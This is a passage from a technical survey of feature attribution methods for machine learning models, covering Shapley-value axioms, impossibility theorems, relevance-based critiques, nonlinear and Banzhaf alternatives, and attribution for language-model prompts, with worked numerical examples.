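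They argue that an attribution can help researchers find an explanation if the researchers turn it into something they can test. They do not claim that attributions are normally explanations in themselves. In one of their examples, from particle physics, researchers suspected that a neural network had worked out certain physical quantities from its training data. The network's performance collapsed when the researchers removed the information about these quantities from the data, and hardly improved when they supplied the quantities explicitly. Both results suggest that the network had already been using the quantities, and the researchers did not need shares to find this out.

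To test an attribution in this way, someone first has to say what it predicts. If the 11 in the example means that the output will fall by 11 when feature 1 returns to its baseline, running the model once shows that it is false, because the output falls by 14. If it means that feature 1 adds 11 on average over the two orders of joining, the claim is correct, but checking it only repeats the calculation. Watson similarly asks for severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. Checking that the shares add up to 14 is not a severe test of what a user infers from them, since they would add up to 14 whether or not the inference was right.

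## What a user can infer from attributions that satisfy the axioms, 2022 to 2026

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how often someone who sees only an attribution can correctly answer a definite question about the model. It does not address whether the axioms are reasonable, and even people who disagree about them can check whether a user's conclusion about the model is true.

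A study of clinical trials calculated Shapley values for the eligibility criteria. It concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this study as an example and prove that such conclusions do not follow in general from any method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity.

### The task and the theorem

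The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise her score. A hospital may ask whether a network's diagnosis depends at all on a watermark on an X-ray.

Suppose the applicant knows that her score either rises or falls with income near its present value. She sees the attribution and guesses "rising" or "falling", perhaps with the help of a coin. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be her lowest chance of being right about any model in which the score rises, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ her lowest chance for any model in which it falls. If she ignores the attribution and guesses "rising" 70% of the time, these chances are 0.7 and 0.3. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its attributions,

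$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1.$$

Guessing already achieves a sum of 1, so the attribution does not improve what the user can guarantee. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours she wants to tell apart, such as a score that changes with income and one that does not.

Linearity, as Bilodeau and colleagues define it, applies only to models that are sums of single-feature functions. It requires each feature to get the attribution that its own function would give it. This follows from additivity and the dummy axiom, as long as the dummy axiom is defined in terms of the model. Baseline Shapley, integrated gradients and the interventional form of SHAP all satisfy linearity.

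The theorem has two further conditions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range over which the user wants to move the feature, as a black image usually does. Second, for each behaviour in question, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way near the input and are piecewise linear, with only a few pieces, elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models do not, since a linear function that rises near the input rises everywhere.

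### Four models of the same applicant

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the score depends only on income $x$. The applicant's income is 4 units, the baseline is 0, and she wants to know how the score behaves for incomes between 3 and 5.

| Score | At 3, 4 and 5 | Attribution of income at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| $3x$ up to 2, then $8 - x$ | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |
| $2x$ up to 2, then 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
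| $6 - x$ up to 3, then $x$ | 3, 4, 5 | −2 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as the output at 4 minus the output at 0. The first three models all have an attribution of 4, although a higher income raises the score in the first, lowers it in the second and makes no difference in the third. Any rule based only on the attribution must give the same answer for all three. The first and last models behave identically near the applicant's income, but their attributions have opposite signs because their outputs at the baseline differ.

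Linearity extends this to models with more features. Adding the same function of credit history to all four scores does not change the attributions of income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. They fix any behaviour near the input, then choose the model's outputs elsewhere to produce any attribution they want. If the baseline is a distribution, they adjust the average output over it.

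A plain gradient would distinguish the first three models, whose slopes are 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, gradients always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods may not. In the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient was correctly zero, but the attribution was 1.

The theorem covers features that can take more than a few values, so it does not strictly apply to the clinical trial, where each criterion is either applied or dropped. But a yes-or-no feature can also receive an attribution of zero and still decide the prediction, as gender did in the admissions model.

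### How often the inference fails

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no rule for interpreting attributions is guaranteed to work, but a single pair of models is enough to prove this, and networks trained on real data might rarely resemble such a pair.

Bilodeau and colleagues first average over simple models. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8. Completeness gives $x$ an attribution of $0.36a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time. For a family of such models, they state that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

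However, the stated condition on the baseline is too weak for this result. It also allows a single baseline of 0.8, for which the attribution is $0.36a - 0.2$ and has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The result seems to need a baseline that averages zero, as in the example. This difference is informative because an attribution measured from a baseline close to the input is nearly a slope.

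They also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. The tables covered wine origins, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone (a shellfish), and the images showed handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. Average accuracy on the seven classification tasks was between 80% and 100%.

For 20 test inputs, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. The recorded outputs showed whether raising the feature led to a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature. They then tried to predict both of these results from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds.

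With SHAP and integrated gradients, the predictions were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Whatever the threshold, "yes" was about as common when the true answer was "no" as when it was "yes". Three local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data: gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. On the images, all the methods were about as good as guessing.

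The tabular data give better evidence about the axioms than the images do, because there local methods, which need not satisfy completeness, sometimes succeeded where complete methods failed. On the images the local methods failed too, so completeness cannot fully explain the failures. The version of SHAP used for images also hides groups of pixels together, while the questions were about single pixels, so it is a weak test of exact Shapley values. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, but a user could not have derived that choice from the axioms.

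### What the theorem leaves open

An attribution of 4 in the income example correctly states the difference between the score at 4 and the score at 0. The theorem does not make it less useful to a user who wants to know that difference. The theorem applies to a user who sees a single attribution. If the applicant could also see the attribution at an income of 5, she could tell the two models apart, because it would be 5 in the first and 3 in the second. She would then be using attributions to look up the model's outputs, which she could do more simply by running the model.

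Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model. Suppose a user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01, and knows that the output never changes by more than the feature does. If there is such a change, it must build up over at least 0.01 of movement, so the output differs from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. Each randomly chosen value in the range therefore has at least a one in five chance of revealing the change, and 11 of them have a more than 90% chance. If the output doesn't depend on the feature at all, this test cannot give a false positive.

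The test requires many more runs of the model when features have to change together. For ten pixels that might carry a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test takes roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Integrated gradients needs a few hundred gradient calculations at most, but the results may not help the user at all with this question.

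Giving up completeness would not solve every problem of this kind. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Hidde Fokkema and others that methods whose attributions change continuously with the input can indicate the wrong direction for an applicant to move. This can happen near the line between acceptance and rejection, where the right direction can suddenly reverse.

### Features that guarantee an output

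Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their colleagues have tested Shapley values against a different question since 2023: which features are enough to guarantee the model's output? Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an overview of this work. They call a set $S$ of features sufficient if every input $z$ that agrees with the actual input $x$ on $S$ has the same output:

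$$z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x).$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. A user never needs to fix an irrelevant feature to guarantee the output, or change one to get a different output.

One of their examples is a model with two features, each 0 or 1:

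| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input $(1, 1)$, the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees this output, while fixing $x_2$ does not, so only feature 1 is relevant.

The Shapley calculation uses average outputs, with all four inputs equally likely. The average is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 1.5 when only $x_2$ is known and 1 when both are known. Feature 1, the relevant feature, raises the average by 0.5 if it is revealed first and lowers it by 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its share is 0. Feature 2, the irrelevant feature, raises the average by 1 if it is revealed first and doesn't change it if it is revealed second, so its share is 0.5, which is the entire attribution.

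This result depends on averages that include outputs with little connection to the input. The two outputs for $x_1 = 0$ cannot occur while feature 1 keeps its actual value, yet changing them changes the shares. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk by Marques-Silva (2026), illustrates this with a three-feature decision tree that returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. In one version the other possible outputs are 0, 4 and 7, and the shares are 0, 0.083 and −0.5. In another they are 0, 2 and 3, and the shares are 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222. The first feature moves from last to first in absolute size, although the tree works the same way for the input in question. If the numbers are only labels for classes, such as types of flower, the attribution depends on an arbitrary numbering.

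### Counting the cases

Small logical functions make a good test because anyone can write down their whole mechanism. For example, a switch with a selector $s$ and two data lines, $d_1$ and $d_0$, returns $d_1$ if $s$ is 1 and $d_0$ if $s$ is 0. With $s = 1$, $d_1 = 1$ and $d_0 = 0$, it returns 1 and $d_0$ plays no part. If all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are ¼ for the selector, ⅜ for $d_1$ and −⅛ for $d_0$. A user would be wrong to infer from the −⅛ that the switch used $d_0$ to produce this output.

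Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that turn four such yes-or-no features into a yes or no. As Marques-Silva reports, the following occurred for at least one input:

| Disagreement with relevance | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero share | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger share than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a share of zero | 11.90% |
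| An irrelevant feature has the largest share of all | 1.90% |

(The last two size comparisons use absolute values.) A function counts if even one of its 16 possible inputs is a bad case, so these percentages overstate how often a typical user would see one. The most serious failure, an irrelevant feature ranked first, occurred in 1,664 of 1,048,576 cases, or about 0.16%. The functions are also not a sample of trained models. The table does establish that a nonzero share doesn't mean a feature is relevant, even when the model is tiny and the calculation is exact.

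Similar examples exist for models with continuous outputs, where Létoffé and colleagues count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance the user sets. Whether a feature is relevant then depends on the tolerance. In the model $x_1 + 0.01x_2$, with both features between 0 and 1, the second feature is relevant if every difference counts and irrelevant if the tolerance is 0.05.

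### Does the user want to know about relevance?

In these papers, an attribution is "misleading" if it disagrees with relevance, so the examples prove that Shapley values are a poor guide to relevance. The examples count against Shapley values as explanations only for users who want to know which features are relevant, or who would assume that attributions show this.

Marques-Silva considers a model that returns 1 if any of four features is 1, and an input where only the last feature is 1. He calls the other three "absolutely unimportant" because the last feature alone guarantees the output. With two features instead of four, the Shapley values at $(0, 1)$ are −⅛ and ⅜. The first value is negative because setting the first feature to 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when the second feature is unknown. If the features are possible grounds for granting a loan, an applicant may well want to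 know which ones she lacked. The −⅛ of the unused data line has the same kind of meaning, though it is harder to see why anyone would want to know it.

The result also depends on the value function. In the model with outputs −2, 2, 1 and 1, the average over all inputs combines four comparisons with single baselines:

| Baseline | Output there | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | 1 | 2 |
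| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A user who compares the input with $(0, 1)$ gets attributions of −1 and 0, which agree with relevance. A user who compares it with $(0, 0)$ gets 1 and 2. These reasonably explain why the output is 1 instead of −2, because both features differ from the input's and both affect the output at $(0, 0)$.

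The zero for feature 1 is harder to defend. It arises because the 1 and the −1 cancel out, like the effects of the hour in the bicycle example. Yet feature 1 is the only feature that can change the output by itself, and few users would guess that from a zero. The objection about relevance is therefore a better defense of nonzero shares for irrelevant features than of zero shares for relevant ones.

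### Keeping the axioms and changing the game

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva do not conclude that researchers should abandon the Shapley value. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva asks whether its theory is incorrect and answers "No!" He blames the value function, which he and his colleagues replace with

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

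This treats attribution as a kind of vote. A set of features wins if it guarantees the output, and a feature gets credit when adding it turns a losing set into a winning one. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voters' power this way in 1954. In the model with outputs −2, 2, 1 and 1, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In the switch, the selector and $d_1$ get ½ each and $d_0$ gets 0. Under this method, a feature's share is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

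Marques-Silva also describes a smaller change that uses the probability that the output stays the same when only the features in $S$ are fixed. With this change, the two features of the first model get ½ and 0, and the numbering of classes no longer affects the attributions. But the problems remain for yes-or-no outputs, and the unused data line in the switch still gets −⅛.

If the problem lies in the value function, the examples do not refute Shapley's axioms, since the old and new shares both satisfy them. For the same reason, the axioms cannot justify choosing the new value function over the old one. Sundararajan and Najmi's comparison of SHAP methods had already led to this conclusion, but in these examples a feature gets nothing under one value function and the whole total under the other. The case for the new value function rests on the requirement that irrelevant features, and no others,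 get zero. This requirement comes from logic and is much stronger than the dummy axiom, which requires zero only for features that do not affect the output at any input.

The new requirement doesn't single out the Shapley value either. Under the new value function, the Shapley values for the beetle with both mutations are still ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, is the fraction of possible groups of other players that a player can turn from losing to winning. It is ¾ for the temperature and ¼ for each mutation. Both measures are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. Someone who prefers the Shapley values because they add up to 1 is relying on completeness again, even though there is no cost here to divide.

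Under the repair, completeness means that the shares add up to 1 whatever the output, so they no longer account for the output's difference from a baseline. The shares are also never negative, so a user cannot tell from them whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Income would get a share of 1 in all four models of the loan applicant. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover the new shares, because they violate completeness for the model's output, but they would not help the applicant work out whether a higher income would raise her score.

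Attributions are likewise still additive over the new value functions, but no longer over the models. For example, if each feature is either 0 or 1, the model $100x_1 + x_2$ outputs 101 only when both features are 1, so at $(1, 1)$ both are needed and each gets ½. With a tolerance of 1, the first feature alone is sufficient and the shares become 1 and 0. No tolerance gives shares in the ratio 100 to 1. When Kumar and colleagues considered dropping additivity, an equal split of this same model made the axiom look necessary.

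### The corrected scores in practice

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient can mean examining every possible input, which is impractical for most neural networks. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore uses a sample of inputs. Its program, nuSHAP, treats a set as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the input being explained on those features has the same output. It then estimates the Shapley values by adding features in many random orders.

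One study ran nuSHAP and the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, giving both programs the same samples. It compared their rankings of features using a score that covers the first five places and gives the top places the most weight. The average score was 0.84 for a small decision tree that classifies irises, 0.37 for a model of income data and 0.00 for a network that reads digits. The study concludes that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests.

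The experiments show that the two programs measure different things, especially on images. They can't show which program is right, because a low score counts against SHAP only if one already accepts relevance as the standard. Marques-Silva and colleagues found it surprising that the score was never 1. But with the weights they describe, even two identical rankings would score only $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 0.97, unless the software rescales the result. The highest scores they report are 0.97, so the programs probably agreed completely in some cases.

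They write that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but this is true at most relative to the sample, and they acknowledge that explanations from a sample may not fully match the model. Suppose the sample from the model with outputs −2, 2, 1 and 1 contains only the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. Either feature alone then distinguishes these inputs, so both look sufficient and each gets ½, although feature 2 is irrelevant in the model. If every value in a table of measurements occurs only once, each feature is sufficient alone and all get equal shares, as they did under conditional SHAP.

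Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 defense of SHAP by Zezhen He, who acknowledges that studies have found limitations but points to the method's extensive use and its contributions to discoveries in science, engineering and business. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. They are right that citations prove nothing about a method. The discoveries are better evidence if somebody confirmed them independently, for instance in a laboratory, because they would show that SHAP can direct researchers to features worth studying. But the support for each discovery would then come from the laboratory, and a method that violated one of the axioms might have suggested the same experiment.

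## Giving up or rewriting the axioms, 2022 to 2026

Some researchers now violate an axiom on purpose. Frye and colleagues had already dropped symmetry to credit causes before their effects, and Marques-Silva and colleagues kept the axioms but changed the cooperative game to which they apply. Others have since given up linearity or completeness, or written new axioms. They usually start from a task, such as ranking features, and keep only the axioms that help with it.

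### Two games with the same shares

Li, Liu and colleagues object to linearity because a linear rule gives the same shares to many different games. Their paper is Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. A small example of the problem needs only three players:

| Group | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
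| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

In the first game, players 1, 2 and 3 always add 3, 2 and 1, so those are their Shapley values. The second game is the same except that every group with exactly one of players 1 and 2 is worth 4 more. Whichever of these two joins first adds 4 more than before, and the other adds 4 less. Each joins first in half of the orders, so the changes cancel out and the Shapley values are still 3, 2 and 1.

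The changes to a game that leave every share as it was make up the null space of the rule. A game with three players has seven worths, and a linear rule turns them into three shares, so at least four independent patterns of change have no effect on the shares. With 20 features there are more than a million such patterns. A pattern that has no effect in one game has none in any other game, whatever its size, so adding 4,000 instead of 4 would make no difference to the shares. The game for the admissions model, where gender and department both had a share of zero, lies entirely in the null space.

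Li and colleagues want to use the shares to rank players, and they judge a ranking by an inclusion test. The test adds the players one at a time, starting with the largest share, and sums the group's worth after each addition. In the first game, the order 1, 2, 3 scores $3 + 5 + 6 = 14$, and no other order scores higher. In the second, it scores $7 + 5 + 6 = 18$, but the order 1, 3, 2 would score 21. Li and colleagues prove that for any game with three or more players, some change from the null space keeps the Shapley values but changes which order scores best.

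Adding games together can do more damage. Li and colleagues give two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking gets the best possible scores, 10 and 9. When the games are added, the Shapley ranking scores −30, the worst possible, while the best ranking scores 0. The example illustrates Luce and Raiffa's earlier concern about additivity. A random search found the pair immediately, so such pairs are probably common among arbitrary games, but they may not be common among games derived from trained models.

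### Fitting the whole game

Their replacement looks for the additive formula that comes closest to the game as a whole. It predicts the worth of a group as a starting value $b$ plus the shares $x_i$ of its members, and chooses $b$ and the shares to minimise

$$\Bigl(\sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl|\, b + \sum_{i \in S} x_i - v(S) \Bigr|^p \Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The larger $p$ is, the more the biggest errors count, and for $p = \infty$ only the biggest one counts. With $p = 2$ this is ordinary least squares. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$, least squares gives the alternative summary described earlier, which is off by ½ when all three features are present. With $p = \infty$ the summary starts at −⅓ and adds ⅓ for each feature present, and is never off by more than ⅓.

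Li and colleagues prove that every rule with $p$ above 1 satisfies four axioms:

- Symmetry holds as before.
- A player who adds the same amount to every group gets exactly that amount, and the other shares are what they would be without that player. (They call this consistency, but it is not Lundberg and Lee's condition of that name. It implies dummy.)
- A player who never lowers the worth of a group does not get a negative share, and one who never raises it does not get a positive share.
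- Adding a constant to all the worths changes no share.

With more than two players, only the rule for $p = 2$ is linear. The rules also do not guarantee completeness, because the fit need not be exact for the full group. Infinitely many rules satisfy these axioms, one for each $p$, so a user has to choose between them on other grounds.

Li and colleagues compared the rules by the inclusion test, using small models built from decision trees on 12 datasets, with 100 inputs for each. They tried six nonlinear rules. Five were of the kind just described, and the sixth, the egalitarian least core, gives up linearity but keeps completeness. The 11 linear rules included the Shapley value. Some of the average scores were:

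| Dataset | Best linear rule | Rule with $p = 5$ | Best nonlinear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 1.85 | 2.48 | 2.59 |
| jannis | 24.53 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| superconduct | 31.64 | 31.67 | 31.95 |
| credit | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.38 |
| EES | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.40 |

The best nonlinear rule beat the best linear one on ten of the datasets, though by less than 2% on six of them. Choosing $p = 5$ in advance would have beaten every linear rule on eight. Requiring linearity therefore seems to make this kind of ranking worse, at least in small tree models, but the experiments did not include neural networks.

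The null space is a weaker argument than the experiments, because the nonlinear rules also give 3, 2 and 1 for the second game in the first table. Their best fit starts at 2 and is off by exactly 2 for every group. Any rule that reduces seven worths to three shares loses information. One of the proofs by Li and colleagues contains the reverse case, a series of games in which the rule with $p = \infty$ always gives shares of 2, 1 and 1, while the Shapley values change from 4/3 each to 2, 1 and 1. Still, a change that does not affect a nonlinear rule's shares in one game can affect them in another.

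Giving up linearity also makes the calculation harder. Li and colleagues could compute the linear rules exactly, but for models with more than 30 features they had to estimate the nonlinear ones from a sample of groups.

### Shares that need not add up

The rule for $p = 2$ is the Banzhaf value, which generalises the voting index that John Banzhaf proposed in 1965. It averages what a player adds over all groups of the other players, with equal weight for each group:

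$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to each order in which the players can join. We can compare it with the Banzhaf value by letting each of the other players be present independently with probability $t$. The Banzhaf value sets $t$ at ½, while the Shapley value averages over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1.

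In 1981 Pradeep Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber showed that the rules satisfying linearity, symmetry and the second and third axioms in the list above are exactly those that average over $t$ with some set of weights. Adding completeness forces equal weights for all $t$, leaving only the Shapley value. Samet and Tauman took the same step in their proof about prices. Anyone who has no total to divide can omit completeness, but then has to choose the weights.

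Completeness can affect how features rank because it fixes the weights given to their contributions. Li and colleagues report a common view that completeness is redundant when only the ranking matters, because it just rescales the shares, which never changes their order. But different weights can change the order. Suppose a model has four features. Feature A alone is worth 3 more than feature B alone, but B is worth 2 more than A when either is joined by exactly one of the other two. When both of the others are present, A and B are worth the same. The Shapley value puts A ahead by ⅓, while the Banzhaf value puts B ahead by ¼.

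Experiments give better support for dropping completeness. On eight of the 12 datasets, the Banzhaf value scored higher in the inclusion test than the ten other linear rules, including the Shapley value. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which rules without completeness often performed better on practical tasks, and they call completeness unnecessary and even unfavourable. That conclusion is fair for those tasks, but none of them requires the shares to add up to the difference between two outputs.

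Other researchers still treat a missing axiom as a fault in itself. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies the Aumann-Shapley method to the members of a social network, compares methods by how many of the four basic axioms they satisfy. The Banzhaf value satisfies only three, because its shares do not sum to the total. Counting axioms does not establish whether a user needs the missing one.

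In this case the researchers do need it, because they report percentages, which make sense only if the shares have a meaningful total. They studied 1.67 million users of the network Bluesky, grouped them by number of followers and added up the shares in each group. For one measure of how much attention a topic received, the top 1% of users had 3.7% of the total, the next 9% had 19.9% and the rest had 76.4%. The researchers add that a large share does not mean the outcome would have been different without the user.

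### Importance across a population

The rules so far explain one prediction at a time. Statisticians often ask instead how important a variable is for predicting an outcome across a whole population, and the answer can be different. In the earlier switch example, the data line $d_0$ played no part in one output, but it matters across all inputs because the switch often returns it.

In 2024 Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman criticised the use of Shapley values for this purpose. The calculation needs a good estimate of predictive performance for every combination of variables, which is hard to get, and the result is a weighted mixture that corresponds to nothing tangible. They proposed axioms of their own, which Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, set out as follows:

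- A variable's importance is zero exactly when the expected outcome, given all the variables, does not depend on it.
- Correlation between the variable and the others does not affect its importance.
- If the expected outcome is a weighted sum of the variables, the importance of each is the square of its coefficient.

The second axiom is included because an important variable can look unimportant when it is correlated with others that carry much of the same information. The third ties the measure to a model statisticians already know how to interpret. As stated, it also makes importance depend on units. Switching a variable from grams to kilograms multiplies its coefficient by a thousand and its importance by a million, so the variables first need a common scale. Economists had used an axiom to rule out this kind of dependence.

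Reyero Lobo and colleagues think the second axiom suits only some purposes. In predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Someone interested in what each variable contributes uniquely may want the overlap to lower their importance, while someone who only wants useful predictors may not. They therefore propose a single "minimal axiom", which says that a variable has zero importance exactly when it gives no information about the outcome that the other variables do not already give:

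$$\psi_j = 0 \iff X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}.$$

Here $\psi_j$ is the importance of variable $X_j$, $Y$ is the outcome, $X_{-j}$ is all the other variables, and $\perp$ means "is independent of".

Under the usual statistical assumption of independent random noise, the minimal axiom agrees with the first axiom of Verdinelli and Wasserman. The two differ if a variable affects only how widely the outcome varies around its average, since that variable has zero importance under the older axiom but not under the minimal one.

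Shapley values violate the minimal axiom. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two variables that have a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. If the worth of a set is the fraction of the outcome's variation it explains, the first variable is worth 1 alone, the second is worth 0.36 alone, and both together are worth 1. The Shapley values are 0.82 and 0.18. The ordinary dummy axiom allows this because the second variable does add something when it is added first. But a scientist who followed up every variable with a nonzero share would waste effort on the second.

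The minimal axiom has a practical justification that doesn't depend on fairness or uniqueness. Statisticians who select variables already test whether a variable adds information beyond the others, and they have methods for limiting false discoveries. They can apply these methods to a measure that is zero when a variable adds no such information. Many measures satisfy the axiom, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect users to choose one that suits their goals.

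If two variables always match, neither adds information to the other, so the axiom would give both zero importance even if together they determined the outcome. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found the same fault in methods that hide one feature at a time. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid it by assuming that no variable is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing duplicates beforehand. The assumption is reasonable for a table of medical measurements, but neighbouring pixels may satisfy it and still each carry almost no information that the others lack.

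### Deleting words from a prompt

For language models, even calculating the worth of a group of features is difficult. In *llmSHAP*, the features can be tokens, sentences or larger pieces of the prompt, and the user removes a feature by deleting it. The baseline is the empty string, which is still a valid input, so the model's response to it can have a nonzero worth.

Deleting part of a text can change the meaning of what remains. For example, removing "no" from "no fever" reverses its meaning. The experiments avoid this problem by using whole symptoms as features. The prompt is a list of a patient's symptoms followed by a question about which disease is most likely, and it still makes sense when some symptoms are missing.

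The model's answer is text, so it also has to be turned into a number. The researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar that list is to the one for the answer to the full prompt. A symptom gets a high share if including it keeps the answer close to the original. The share doesn't measure whether the symptom made the diagnosis more accurate or the model more confident.

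Language models usually choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The worth of a group then varies between runs, while Shapley's theorem assumes it is fixed. Completeness is the first axiom to fail. With two symptoms, A and B, the calculation uses the worth of A alone twice. It adds half of that worth to A's share, for when A joins first, and subtracts half from B's share, for when B joins A. These normally cancel in the total, but if the first use comes from a run that gives 0.8 and the second from a run that gives 0.7, the shares add up to 0.05 too much.

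The paper compares four ways of calculating the shares:

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time | Only on average | Only if the sampled worths match | Only if the sampled worths match |
| One stored answer per group | Exact | Exact for the stored answers | Exact for the stored answers |
| Sliding window | Fails | Fails | Holds for fixed answers |
| Removing one feature at a time | Fails | Holds for fixed answers | Holds for fixed answers |

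The paper marks symmetry and dummy as satisfied in the first row, but says they are guaranteed only if the required equalities are observed. In practice, a symptom that makes no real difference will usually get a small nonzero share because the sampled answers differ by chance.

Storing one answer per group restores all three axioms because it fixes the worths. But the shares then describe only one set of random answers, and another set would give different shares. The paper warns that users may think the model is less random than it is. Satisfying an axiom exactly for the stored answers can therefore hide randomness that users ought to know about.

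The sliding window saves time by calculating Shapley values for a few neighbouring features while keeping the rest in the prompt. With ten features, storing answers takes 1,024 calls to the model, while windows of three features take at most 64. The price is that interchangeable features can get different shares depending on their position. In the paper's own example, two such features get 1 and 0.75, and all the shares add up to 3.25 instead of 2. (The paper prints different numbers, because its calculation leaves out the features outside the window, but the conclusion is the same.)

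In the experiments, the shares from stored answers were closest to the shares from new answers, and removing one symptom at a time gave the least stable results. Because the Shapley calculation is the standard of comparison, the experiments measure how well the shortcuts approximate it but do not test whether the Shapley shares explain the diagnosis.

The paper sets linearity aside because it never adds games together. Without linearity, the remaining axioms do not single out the Shapley value because, as shown earlier, equal division among the non-dummy features also satisfies them. Linearity would also be useful when a user collects several sets of stored answers, since it guarantees that averaging the shares from each set gives the shares for the average worth.

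### A uniqueness theorem for one path

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, keep completeness and linearity but separate two questions that earlier uniqueness theorems had combined: how to divide the change in output along a given path from the baseline to the input, and which path to use.

For a path $\gamma(t)$, they define the trace of feature $i$ as the rate at which that feature changes the output at each point:

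$$h_i(t) = \partial_i f\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

They prove that, under their axioms, the attribution of feature $i$ must be the integral of its trace from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. Besides completeness, linearity and dummy, the axioms require that attributions not depend on the speed of travel along the path, and that each feature's attribution depend only on its own trace. The theorem also assumes that, for any possible trace of one feature, the class of models contains a model in which that feature has this trace and all the others have a trace of zero.

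The result can be proved using such a model, in which only feature $i$ affects the output along the path. The other features get zero attribution by dummy, so by completeness feature $i$ gets the whole change in output, which is the integral of its trace. Feature $i$ has the same trace in the original model, so it must get the same attribution there.

The axioms single out the integral largely because they require each attribution to depend only on its own trace. Zhang and colleagues defend this requirement on the grounds that a rule without it would no longer attribute the output feature by feature along a path. This defense is reasonable if one has already decided to add up small changes along one path, but the requirement excludes any rule that corrects a feature's share based on what the other features do. Completeness is also needed, since twice the integral would satisfy all the other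 axioms.

In the earlier rectangle example, the theorem confirms the different shares along the two paths but gives no reason to prefer either path. Zhang and colleagues say so and justify their choice of path separately.

They start with random images and move them until their distribution matches that of real images, choosing the movement with the smallest total squared speed. Each photograph's baseline is the random image it started from, found by tracing the movement backwards. In the ideal case every path is a straight line, so the method is integrated gradients with a different baseline for each input. In practice a neural network learns to approximate the movement, and the paths are slightly curved.

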